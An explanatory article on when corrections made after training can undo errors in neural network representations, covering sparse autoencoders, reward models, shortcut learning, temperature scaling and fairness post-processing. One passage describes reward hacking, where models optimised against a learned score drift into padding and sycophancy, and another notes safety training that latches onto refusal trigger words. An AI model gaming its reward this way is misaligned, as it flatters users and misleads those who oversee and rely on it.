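# When corrections made after training can and cannot undo errors in learned representations

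## Learned directions and corrections made after training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set automatically during training. When training leaves an error, developers usually try a post-hoc correction, a change made after the main training run, rather than start again. Some of these corrections repair the error completely, but others remove only the symptom that developers were measuring and leave most of the damage in place.

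In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied a sparse autoencoder, a tool for inspecting language models, whose measurements were systematically too low. Rescaling the measurements corrected the underestimate, but most of the performance gap between this autoencoder and a better-trained version remained. Their explanation is that the flawed training had also given the autoencoder worse directions, which rescaling cannot change.

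### Activations and directions

A network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long. Together, a layer's activations are the network's representation of the input at that layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the list it receives, so an early layer's contribution can persist to the end. A final layer or function, called the readout, turns the last list into a prediction or a score.

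A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction in that space can stand for a property of the input. One measures how strongly the property is present by projecting the activations onto the direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations strengthens the property. The early example that popularized the idea came from word representations, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many directions found later, including ones for the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places. Researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when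 they increased the activation along it, the model's text drifted towards the topic of the bridge.

Whether such a direction exists can depend on how researchers describe the property. In their survey, Lee and colleagues discuss a study of a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes (simple classifiers that read off a direction) to the model's activations and could tell white stones from black ones only 62–75% of the time. When they labeled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

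Some properties have no single direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also discuss how networks seem to store more properties than they have dimensions, which complicates repairs. If they do, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a change along one also shifts the readings along its neighbours.

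### How training moves directions

The network learns these directions through gradient descent. Developers choose only the loss, a formula that gives a single number for how badly the network does on some examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, adjusts all the weights by a small amount to lower the loss, and repeats with fresh examples. A direction comes to represent sentiment or a famous bridge because weights that produce it lower the loss.

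Language models are first pretrained on trillions of tokens of text, which is the longest stage of their training. The pretraining loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to each actual next token, summed over the text. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights, on a smaller and more selective dataset and often with a different loss. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, completes the sentence correctly and then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

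Gradient descent responds only to the loss, so the directions a network learns follow the loss even where it differs from what the designer wanted. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a two-layer network on an artificial task in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone gives any information about it. The third entry is a shortcut, because it agrees with the label in nearly all the training examples but has no part in the rule.

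Gradient descent learns the shortcut first, and the weights' component along the shortcut direction grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a large margin. Those examples then contribute little to the gradient, so learning slows and the component for the real rule stays small. For long inputs, the trained network is right on almost every example where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on almost all the others. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

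The theorem assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the real rule as well. A correction made after training can then use the direction for the real rule, which may be barely present if exceptions become vanishingly rare.

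The designer of the artificial task could write down the correct rule, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question. Developers therefore train language models on a proxy, such as a score learned from human ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true value of an answer minus its proxy score. Early in training, a high score goes along with real quality. Later, strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the data used to learn the score, and there the score and real quality diverge. The typical results are padding and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.

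### Sparse autoencoders, reward models and safety-tuned models

Much of the evidence on corrections made after training comes from three kinds of system. One is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, simple network that researchers train to make another network's activations readable. It approximates each list of activations as a constant plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the strengths. The penalty keeps the sum short, as intended, but it also pulls each remaining strength below its proper value. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected it. An SAE's errors affect how researchers read the language model under study but don't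 change the model itself.

To build a reward model, which scores answers, developers take a language model, attach a small linear readout that turns its final activations into one number, and train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The standard form uses Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of comparisons, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer people chose. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The scores then guide the training of another model, which learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Some of the reward model's bias comes from the preference data, and some comes from the underlying language model. *Reward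 Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values despite identical preference training.

Safety fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further and is meant to make it refuse harmful requests and behave well otherwise. It is a post-hoc correction of behaviour that pretraining produced, and it can go wrong in the same way the artificial task did. *DeShortcut-Align* describes safety training in which the model quickly picks up formatting and trigger words that accompany refusals in the data. The loss collapses early, leaving little gradient for learning to recognise harmful intent.

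The explanation in *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) is an intuition that fits the observed training curves, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof. The mechanism looks much the same in both.

### What a correction may change

Corrections differ in how much of the system they change. The smallest change only the network's output scores. For example, if a classifier's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, a developer can fit a formula that maps 90% to 70% using only stored scores, known outcomes and a few fitted numbers. If the formula depends only on the score and always increases with it, the ranking of answers stays the same, and answers with equal scores remain tied. A formula that also uses another input, such as an answer's length, can reorder the answers.

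Other corrections change the network's activations or its readout but leave the rest of its weights fixed. A developer can rescale the activations along a direction, delete the direction, or replace the readout with a new one fitted to the old activations. To fit a new linear readout, the developer runs the network on the correction data to collect activations, then solves a small statistical problem. The result depends on what the activations already contain. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a linear reward readout on a frozen model of images and text, also makes the point that the representation determines the signal such a readout can extract.

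Fine-tuning may change all the weights, and therefore the learned directions. It costs more than the lighter corrections but usually far less than a new pretraining run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of these costs for a model with 32 billion weights. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and its follow-up stages, and 9 to post-training. For another model, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining and 4,000 of post-training.

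These ratios somewhat understate the compute that post-training requires. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. Post-training's share of compute is also growing. It took only about 5% of DeepSeek R1's compute, but the Olmo team later continued reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Still, a developer fixing one known fault seldom needs a new recipe.

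Developers make corrections after pretraining partly to save money. Many also build on models whose weights are public but whose pretraining data are not, so they could not repeat the original run even if they had the money. These later changes can improve a model a lot. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its developers updated only the post-training.

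### Whether a repair exists, and whether anyone can find it

A type of correction can fix a type of error in practice only if some setting of the correction removes the error and a developer can find that setting with the data available.

Whether a correction made after training can undo an error depends on the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a setting that removed the rescaled SAE's underestimate, but no setting closed the gap in reconstruction quality, at least in their experiment.

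The main difficulty also changes as corrections alter more of the model. When a correction only applies a formula to the scores, the best setting is easy to find but may not be good enough. With fine-tuning, a good setting almost certainly exists if the same architecture could have learned the task properly, because the weights from that better run are one possible setting. The difficulty is reaching a good setting from the current weights with a limited dataset and a loss that may have flaws of its own.

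A correction that is easy to fit can still fail if the data are poorly chosen. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the choice of comparison pairs determined which reward the readout learned, and the readout learned more from automatically mined pairs than from the same number of pairs from a curated dataset. In the artificial task with the shortcut, if the third entry agrees with the label in every correction example, the shortcut and the real rule give identical answers on all of them. Even a million such examples would give a developer no evidence for preferring one to the other, but a modest number of examples where the third entry and the label disagree would distinguish them.

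## Errors of scale, errors of direction and lost information

Suppose a reward model is meant to measure answer quality. It may have learned the right direction but produce values along it that are too low or too high, which is a scale error. It may have learned a direction that partly tracks something else, such as answer length, which is a direction error. Or its representation may no longer contain the difference between a good answer and a bad one. This is lost information, which no function of the representation can recover. Real errors are often mixtures, and simple geometry shows how much of a mixture rescaling can remove.

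### What rescaling leaves behind

Let the true contribution of a property to the activations be g·d, where g is its strength and d is a direction of length 1. Training has instead produced a direction u, also of length 1, at an angle θ to d, and the system reports a strength m along it. The squared error is the squared length of the gap between the two arrows:

|g·d − m·u|² = g² − 2gm cos θ + m²

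A correction that only rescales can choose any m but has to keep u. The error is lowest at m = g cos θ, and putting that value back into the formula gives

g² − g² cos² θ = g² sin² θ

The best rescaling ends at the foot of the perpendicular from the tip of the true arrow to the line through u. The remaining error is the length of that perpendicular, g sin θ, and no rescaling can make it smaller.

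If the reported strength is also 20% below the best-fitting value, then m = 0.8g cos θ. This much shrinkage is realistic for a sparse autoencoder. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports about 20% for autoencoders trained on an Othello-playing model, though only about 2% for chess. The error as a share of g² is then sin² θ + 0.04 cos² θ. At 30 degrees, this is 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28. Perfect rescaling removes the 0.03, which is about a tenth of the error. At 0 degrees, the error is 0.04 and rescaling removes all of it.

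| Angle between learned and true direction | Relative squared error with 20% shrinkage | After the best rescaling | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.04 | 0 | 100% |
| 10° | 0.07 | 0.03 | 56% |
| 20° | 0.15 | 0.12 | 23% |
| 30° | 0.28 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 45° | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4% |

The formula also shows why a low magnitude is weak evidence of a scale error. At 30 degrees the best-fitting strength is 0.87g, so the output is 13% too short even when nothing has shrunk it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the same point about sparse autoencoders, where a reconstruction that is unbiased but imperfect must have a smaller mean squared length than its input. A developer who stretched the output back to its full length g would get an error of 0.27, compared with 0.25 at the best-fitting strength. Beyond about 34 degrees, stretching to full length gives a larger error than leaving the 20% shrinkage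 alone.

To separate the two components, a developer can freeze the learned directions and refit only the strengths. The error that disappears was scale error.

### Why a new scale cannot fix a wrong ranking

Many systems need only the order of the scores to be right. Suppose a reward model's direction tilts 30 degrees away from quality and towards length, so that, in suitable units, its score is 0.87 × quality + 0.5 × length. Answer A has quality 2 and length 1, and scores 2.24. Answer B has quality 1 and length 3, and scores 2.37, so the model ranks it above A even though its quality is lower.

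Applying an increasing function to the scores afterwards doesn't change their order, so B still wins, and every other pair that the model puts in the wrong order stays wrong. There can be many such pairs. If differences in quality and length are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a tilt of θ degrees misorders θ/180 of all pairs, or one in six at 30 degrees.

Dropping the requirement that the function increases doesn't help much. An answer with quality 1 and length 2.73 also scores 2.23, the same as A, so a formula that uses only the score has to treat the two alike. A formula that also uses length can recover the quality of every answer in this example by subtracting half the length from the score and dividing the result by 0.87. To use it, the developer must measure the length, which is easy, and know how heavily the model weights it, which may not be easy.

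### Mixed properties and missing ones

The same arithmetic works inside a representation. Let a and b be the strengths of two properties, and suppose a network stores two mixtures of them, p = a + 0.5b and q = 0.5a + b. Each number depends on both properties, but the matrix of weights is invertible, so anyone who knows the matrix can recover a and b with a linear map: a = (4p − 2q)/3 and b = (4q − 2p)/3. If p is 2.5 and q is 2, then a is 2 and b is 1.

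If only p survives, there is no such map. The pairs (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2.5, 0) all give p = 2.5, so p alone cannot determine which pair produced it. Someone who knows that b is usually near zero can make a good guess at a, but the guess will be wrong when b is far from zero.

Some cases fall between mixed and missing information. Suppose the second stored number is a + 0.51b, almost a copy of p. The matrix still has an inverse, so a correction exists, but b is 100 times the difference between the two numbers. An error of 0.01 in either one shifts the estimate of b by 1, which makes the correction useless on noisy activations.

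Information theory has a general statement of the limit. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain a property Y is, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation Z. Their difference, I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), is the mutual information. The data processing inequality says that for any function c,

I(Y; c(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z)

A correction c that takes only the representation Z as its input cannot add information about the property Y. Tulsiani (2025) proves this in two steps in *Information and Coding Theory*. Anyone who knows Z can compute c(Z), so learning c(Z) as well leaves the uncertainty about Y unchanged. Discarding Z and keeping only c(Z) then cannot reduce that uncertainty.

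Suppose a and b are two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and only their sum is kept. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals a, but a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves both values of a equally likely. The sum therefore carries half of the one bit of information in a, and the best possible guess is right 75% of the time. No processing of the sum can improve on that. The inequality doesn't cover corrections that add information from another source, as the length formula did.

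### Information that is present but hard to use

Strictly speaking, language models hardly ever lose information about their input, even though each layer compresses and combines what it receives. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that in a standard transformer with smooth components and random initial weights, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one, and that training preserves this. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, with no collisions.

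The coin tosses show why this is less surprising than it sounds. With weights 1 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, the four possible outcomes give the sums 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the sum reveals both tosses. Equal weights are a special case, and almost any other pair would have avoided the problem. A model likewise maps a finite number of possible prompts to real-valued activations, which leaves room to keep the prompts distinct. Nikolaou and colleagues list exceptions, including quantization, which rounds numbers to a few allowed values, and two tokens that share exactly the same initial vector. Sparse autoencoders are also likely to lose information, because they set most strengths to exactly zero.

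When a developer can't read a property from a representation, this usually doesn't show that the information is lost. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure how much information a limited predictor can use. It fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear readouts, and defines usable information as the amount by which access to the representation Z lowers the best prediction loss that any member of V can reach. If V contains every function, this equals mutual information. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does, though an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message increases the usable information. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such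 processing only makes existing information easier to use.

A failed linear readout therefore doesn't prove that information is missing, and a more flexible readout may succeed. But since the activations identify the prompt, a powerful enough readout could reconstruct the text and work out the answer from scratch. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that such a reconstruction has only one correct result and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A readout that does this is a second model rather than a repair of the first that takes little compute.

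### No correction, or no way to choose one

Even with perfect knowledge of the truth, rescaling cannot correct a tilted direction, and applying an increasing function cannot correct a wrong ranking. In other cases a working correction exists, but several corrections fit the available data equally well and only one of them is right. Statisticians then say that the data do not identify the correction.

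Even if nobody knows the weights in the mixtures p and q, the inverse matrix exists. Independent component analysis tries to find it from many observed pairs (p, q) by looking for an unmixing whose outputs are statistically independent. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), this works if a and b are independent and do not follow a Gaussian distribution. If they are Gaussian, rotating them (after putting both on the same scale) gives exactly the same distribution of data, so even infinitely many observations would not identify the right rotation.

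Even in the favourable case, the analysis can find the directions but not their scale, because one can always double a source and halve its weights without changing the data, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes. Rescaling, by contrast, can correct only the scale. Two examples with known values of a and b would fully determine both, provided that the readings are exact and neither example is a multiple of the other.

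Reward models have a version of this problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Sometimes this is harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) discusses people who see everything that happens in a sequence of events and choose between sequences according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Their choice probabilities for all pairs determine each sequence's total reward up to an added constant, and that constant doesn't change which behaviour is best.

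It matters which problem a developer has, because fixing one can worsen the other. If no allowed correction works, more data won't help, and the developer has to allow a wider class of corrections. But a wider class usually contains more candidates that fit the same data, so choosing between them takes more varied data. A rough check is to look at the error on the correction data. If it stays high however well the developer fits the correction, the class is probably too narrow. If it is low there but high on new kinds of input, the data probably didn't single out the right candidate.

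### Whether full fine-tuning can repair anything

One objection is that full fine-tuning could, in principle, repair any of these errors. It can change the old directions, and it starts again from the original input, so the data processing inequality, applied to the old activations, does not limit it.

Good weights exist for any task that the architecture could have learned properly, but reaching them is difficult.

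In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on a ten-class dataset. They added a small box to 60% of the training images, with a position that gave away the class, and the network learned to use it. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes. Afterwards it correctly classified 76% of box-free images, but only 24% of images with boxes in random positions. When the researchers swapped the image and kept the box, the network still chose the class matching the box's position 83% of the time.

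Lubana and colleagues also reached a better solution with a different loss, which pushed the weights away from the old solution and penalized differences between the average activations for images with and without boxes. That network scored 74% without boxes and 73% with random ones, and it followed the box over the image only 9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The comparison isn't quite fair to ordinary fine-tuning, since the new loss also used the original images with boxes. In a harder task with 100 classes, the new loss removed only part of the network's dependence on the boxes.

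Much of this is the identification problem again. A clean image contains no box, so it provides no evidence that boxes are uninformative. A network that ignores boxes and one that follows them whenever they appear can do equally well on all 2,500 images, and gradient descent ended near its starting point. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the general difficulty that the updates cannot separate the part of the training signal that makes a task learnable from the part that only accompanies it.

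*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case simple enough for proofs. The model is linear, with each coefficient the product of two trained numbers, and it starts with some features that matter for the new task and some that don't. In the limit the paper analyses, gradient descent behaves as if it minimized a penalty. The penalty is zero for a coefficient that keeps its inherited sign, the size of the coefficient for a new feature, and twice the size for a coefficient that reverses its inherited sign. It is the same for relevant and irrelevant inherited features.

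If the data contain no noise, training on enough examples corrects all the inherited errors. With noise, training that stops at the right moment is guaranteed only to find all the relevant features and add no new irrelevant ones. Inherited irrelevant features can remain, and a larger sample does not in general remove them, though their combined weight shrinks as the sample grows, so the damage may become small. An alternative method that puts a light explicit penalty on inherited features removes the irrelevant ones completely. In this model, therefore, the data are good enough to identify the right features, and irrelevant ones remain because of how gradient descent uses its starting point.

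How long a repair takes also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, but their internal representation of those rules stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more training steps.

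The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At a tenth of the rate, the outputs took about 10 times as many steps to change and the representations about 100 times as many. This would be expected if a steady gradient changes the outputs and only accumulated random noise degrades the representations. A steady gradient moves the weights in proportion to the number of steps, but random updates partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of that number. Once the outputs fit the new data, the loss produces no gradient specifically against the old representation.

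A developer can train for longer or let the weights move further, but both have drawbacks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that the longer a model has been pretrained, the more a change of a given size damages its existing abilities. After fine-tuning, OLMo-1B, a small open model, did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. Restricting how far the weights moved reduced such damage but also limited what the model could learn. A larger model with 7 billion weights didn't show the effect at 3 trillion tokens. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that very long training also reduces a model's ability to learn at all, though the decline comes later in larger models.

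Lubana and colleagues did break the network's reliance on the box with ordinary fine-tuning, by using a large learning rate. They expect such large steps to distort the useful features too, so much that fine-tuning would need about as much data as training from scratch.

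## Calibrating a model's probabilities

Temperature scaling, one of the lightest post-hoc corrections, fits a single number, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight in a network. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to correct overconfidence, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective post-hoc calibration method.

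### Dividing the logits by one number

A classifier's readout produces a number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits in the example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

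To choose T, a developer runs the network on labeled examples it did not train on and stores the logits. The developer then searches for the T that minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The weights stay fixed, and the search takes a fraction of a second.

Adjusting one number can correct much of a network's overconfidence because of how that overconfidence seems to arise. When a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new examples may not rise to match. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a stage when the network's probabilities got worse.

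"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) measured miscalibration by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Temperature scaling cut this error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that classified small photographs into 100 classes.

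More flexible corrections did no better. A version with a separate factor for each class also reached 1.3%, and the factors it learned were nearly equal, so this network's miscalibration was almost entirely in the overall scale of its logits. A version that could mix the logits of different classes overfitted the 5,000 validation images and finished at 25.5%, worse than no correction.

Temperature scaling can't change which class a network ranks first, so it doesn't change accuracy either, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. A network that ranks "wolf" above "husky" for a photograph of a husky will still do so afterwards, but with less confidence.

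With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs gets the more confident prediction. Logits of 2, 0 and −10 give a top probability of 88%, and logits of 3, 0 and 0 give 91%. At T = 3 these become 65% and 58%, because the second input has two other classes that gain substantial probability and the first has only one.

Language models also use a softmax, over possible next tokens, so a developer can fit T the same way. This calibrates the probability of the next token, which differs from the probability that an answer is true. A model divides its probability among the many ways to word the same answer. The two probabilities are much closer for a multiple-choice question with one token per option.

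### Errors that a calibrated score hides

A calibrated model's scores are right on average. Of the inputs it scores 0.6, 60% are positive, but 0.6 may still be the wrong probability for every one of them. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) separate this error in individual scores from calibration error.

Let Y be the outcome, either 1 or 0, and let S be the model's score. Let C be the actual frequency of positive outcomes among inputs with that score, and let Q be the true probability of a positive outcome given everything in the input. Writing E for the average over all inputs,

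E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²]

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The cross terms vanish because Q averages to C among inputs with the same score, and Y averages to Q among identical inputs.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.6 to two equally large groups of patients. In one group 90% have the disease, and in the other 30% do. Overall, 60% have the disease, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Its mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both true rates are 0.3 away from the score, so 0.3² = 0.09 of the error is grouping loss. The remaining 0.15, which is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, is irreducible.

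If the model had given all these patients a score of 0.8, the error would have been 0.28, and recalibration would have reduced it to 0.24 at best. Any function of the score assigns the same number to both groups, and the best single number for them is 0.6.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that recalibration can raise the grouping loss but never lower it. The loss rises, for example, when a formula maps scores of 0.55 and 0.65 to the same value even though their true frequencies differ, because inputs that had different scores now share one.

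The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities. The researchers therefore used a decision tree to divide inputs with similar scores into regions, based on the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. If accuracy differs between regions, the true probabilities differ among inputs with similar scores. The method misses variation within a region, so its estimate is a lower bound.

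The tree takes the network's own activations as input, so any grouping loss it finds comes from distinctions that the representation still contains and that a different readout could use.

Recalibration reduced the calibration loss of ConvNeXt Tiny, an image classifier, from 0.017 to 0.000 on a test set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Its estimated grouping loss rose from 0.036 to 0.039. The rise is probably estimation noise, since the estimates for some other networks fell slightly, and recalibration cannot lower the true grouping loss. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was still strongly overconfident on some kinds of images and underconfident on others.

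### When the hidden error matters for a decision

Whether a grouping loss leads to bad decisions depends on the threshold for acting. In the medical example, suppose a doctor treats everyone whose probability of disease is at least 50%. With the calibrated score, the doctor treats both groups, which is the right choice for 60% of patients. With the true rates, the doctor would treat only the first group and be right for 80%. But if treatment is so harmless that the threshold is 20%, the doctor would treat both groups even with the true rates.

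In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to estimate how much a correction will improve decisions. They tested the estimates on six pretrained models and 14 hate speech detection datasets, with 11 decision thresholds that reflected different judgments of how bad it is to miss hate speech compared with removing harmless posts.

The estimated loss from miscalibration predicted the benefit of recalibration well, with a squared correlation of 0.88. The usual measures of calibration error predicted it very poorly, because a model's probabilities can be badly calibrated and still fall on the right side of the decision threshold. For example, if a model reports 90% for events that happen 70% of the time, a threshold of 50% gives the same decision with either number.

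Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to the scores, gave better decisions than any of the newer recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster. Fine-tuning the last layer gave larger gains, as did stacking, which trains a second model on the representation together with the first model's output. However, one type of stacked model required about ten million times as much computation as isotonic regression.

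Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried a compromise that needs less computation, recalibrating separately within regions of the representation. In the medical example, this would replace 0.6 with 0.9 for one group and 0.3 for the other if the regions matched the groups. It improved on ordinary recalibration, but by less than fine-tuning or stacking did. A developer can estimate the grouping loss first and use the heavier correction only if the estimate is high.

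### Calibration when the data change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to fit the temperature T come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will later receive. If the inputs change, and the network's 80% predictions go from being right 80% of the time to 60%, the old temperature will still produce 80%.

The 2022 experiments on grouping loss show how large such changes can be. The vision transformer ViT B-16 had a calibration loss of 0.004 on ordinary photographs and 0.044 on the artistic renditions, while its accuracy fell from 81% to 30%. Calibration loss also rose for a version of the language model BART fine-tuned to recognize five topics of questions posted on Yahoo Answers, from 0.026 on those topics to 0.091 on five new ones.

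Recalibration brought all four of these losses to 0.000, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues fitted it on half of the new test data, using the correct labels. Someone who has only unlabeled data from the new setting can't do this.

The grouping loss also rose on unfamiliar data, and recalibrating with new labels would not have reduced it. For ConvNeXt Tiny, the estimate was 0.002 on ordinary photographs and 0.036 on the renditions. For BART, it was 0.000 on the familiar topics and 0.015 on the new ones, both before and after recalibration. A network's score can apparently summarize its representation well on familiar data and poorly elsewhere, so a test on familiar data may make recalibration look sufficient when it isn't.

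### Equalizing error rates between groups

Developers also adjust outputs to equalize a model's error rates across groups of people. Even perfectly accurate probabilities may leave these rates unequal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same across groups. For a lender, this means that among people who would repay, every group must have the same chance of a loan, and the same must hold among people who would default.

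"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" describes a method that does not change the trained model. It needs the model's scores, the actual outcomes and the group labels for a sample of people. For each group, it calculates the true and false positive rates at every score threshold. It then looks for the best combination of rates that all groups can reach and sets each group's threshold to match. Often the groups cannot reach the same combination with one fixed threshold each, so the method may choose at random between two thresholds for a group.

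Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In group 2, it approves 60% and 20%, respectively. If the lender has only these yes-or-no predictions, it cannot raise group 2's approval rate among repayers to 80% without also approving more defaulters. It can lower group 1's rate by randomly approving 73% of the people in group 1 the model accepts and 7% of those it rejects. Group 1's rates are then also 60% and 20%.

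The correction has made the decisions fairer under this definition by making the predictions for group 1 worse. Hardt and colleagues consider this an incentive, since the lender can do better only by collecting data that predict repayment well in every group.

They also proved that if the starting score is the true probability of the outcome, given the group and all the other features, then the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds can be built from the score and the group alone. This is because the true probability already contains everything the other features reveal about the outcome. If the score is only close to the true probability, the corrected predictor is close to the best one. For a loss between 0 and 1, its extra loss is at most 2√2 (about 2.8) times the largest gap between the distributions of the starting score and the true probability, measured within each group and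 outcome.

### A case where correcting afterwards fails

Srebro, one of the method's inventors, soon co-wrote a critique of it, *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017). The paper gives an example in which the correction makes a model useless even though a good and fair model exists.

The outcome Y is a fair coin toss. The group A matches Y with probability 1 − ε, and another feature X matches Y with probability 1 − 2ε, independently of A given Y. With ε = 0.1, A is right 90% of the time and X is right 80% of the time. A model that only has to minimize errors predicts Y from A and ignores X, since A is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree.

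This model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The correction uses only the model's prediction and the group, which are the same number. To satisfy equalized odds, it has to ignore that number and treat everyone alike, so it is wrong half the time. Predicting Y from X would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 20%. As ε shrinks, that error rate approaches zero, while the corrected model's stays at 50%.

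The failure depends on what the model outputs. If it reports the true probability instead of a yes or no, the same data give four different scores:

| Group A | Feature X | True probability that Y = 1 | Yes-or-no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 31% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 0 |

With a threshold of 80% for people with A = 1 and 10% for people with A = 0, the corrected decision equals X for everyone. The error rate is 20%, the lowest that equalized odds allows here. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no had removed the information about X that the correction needed.

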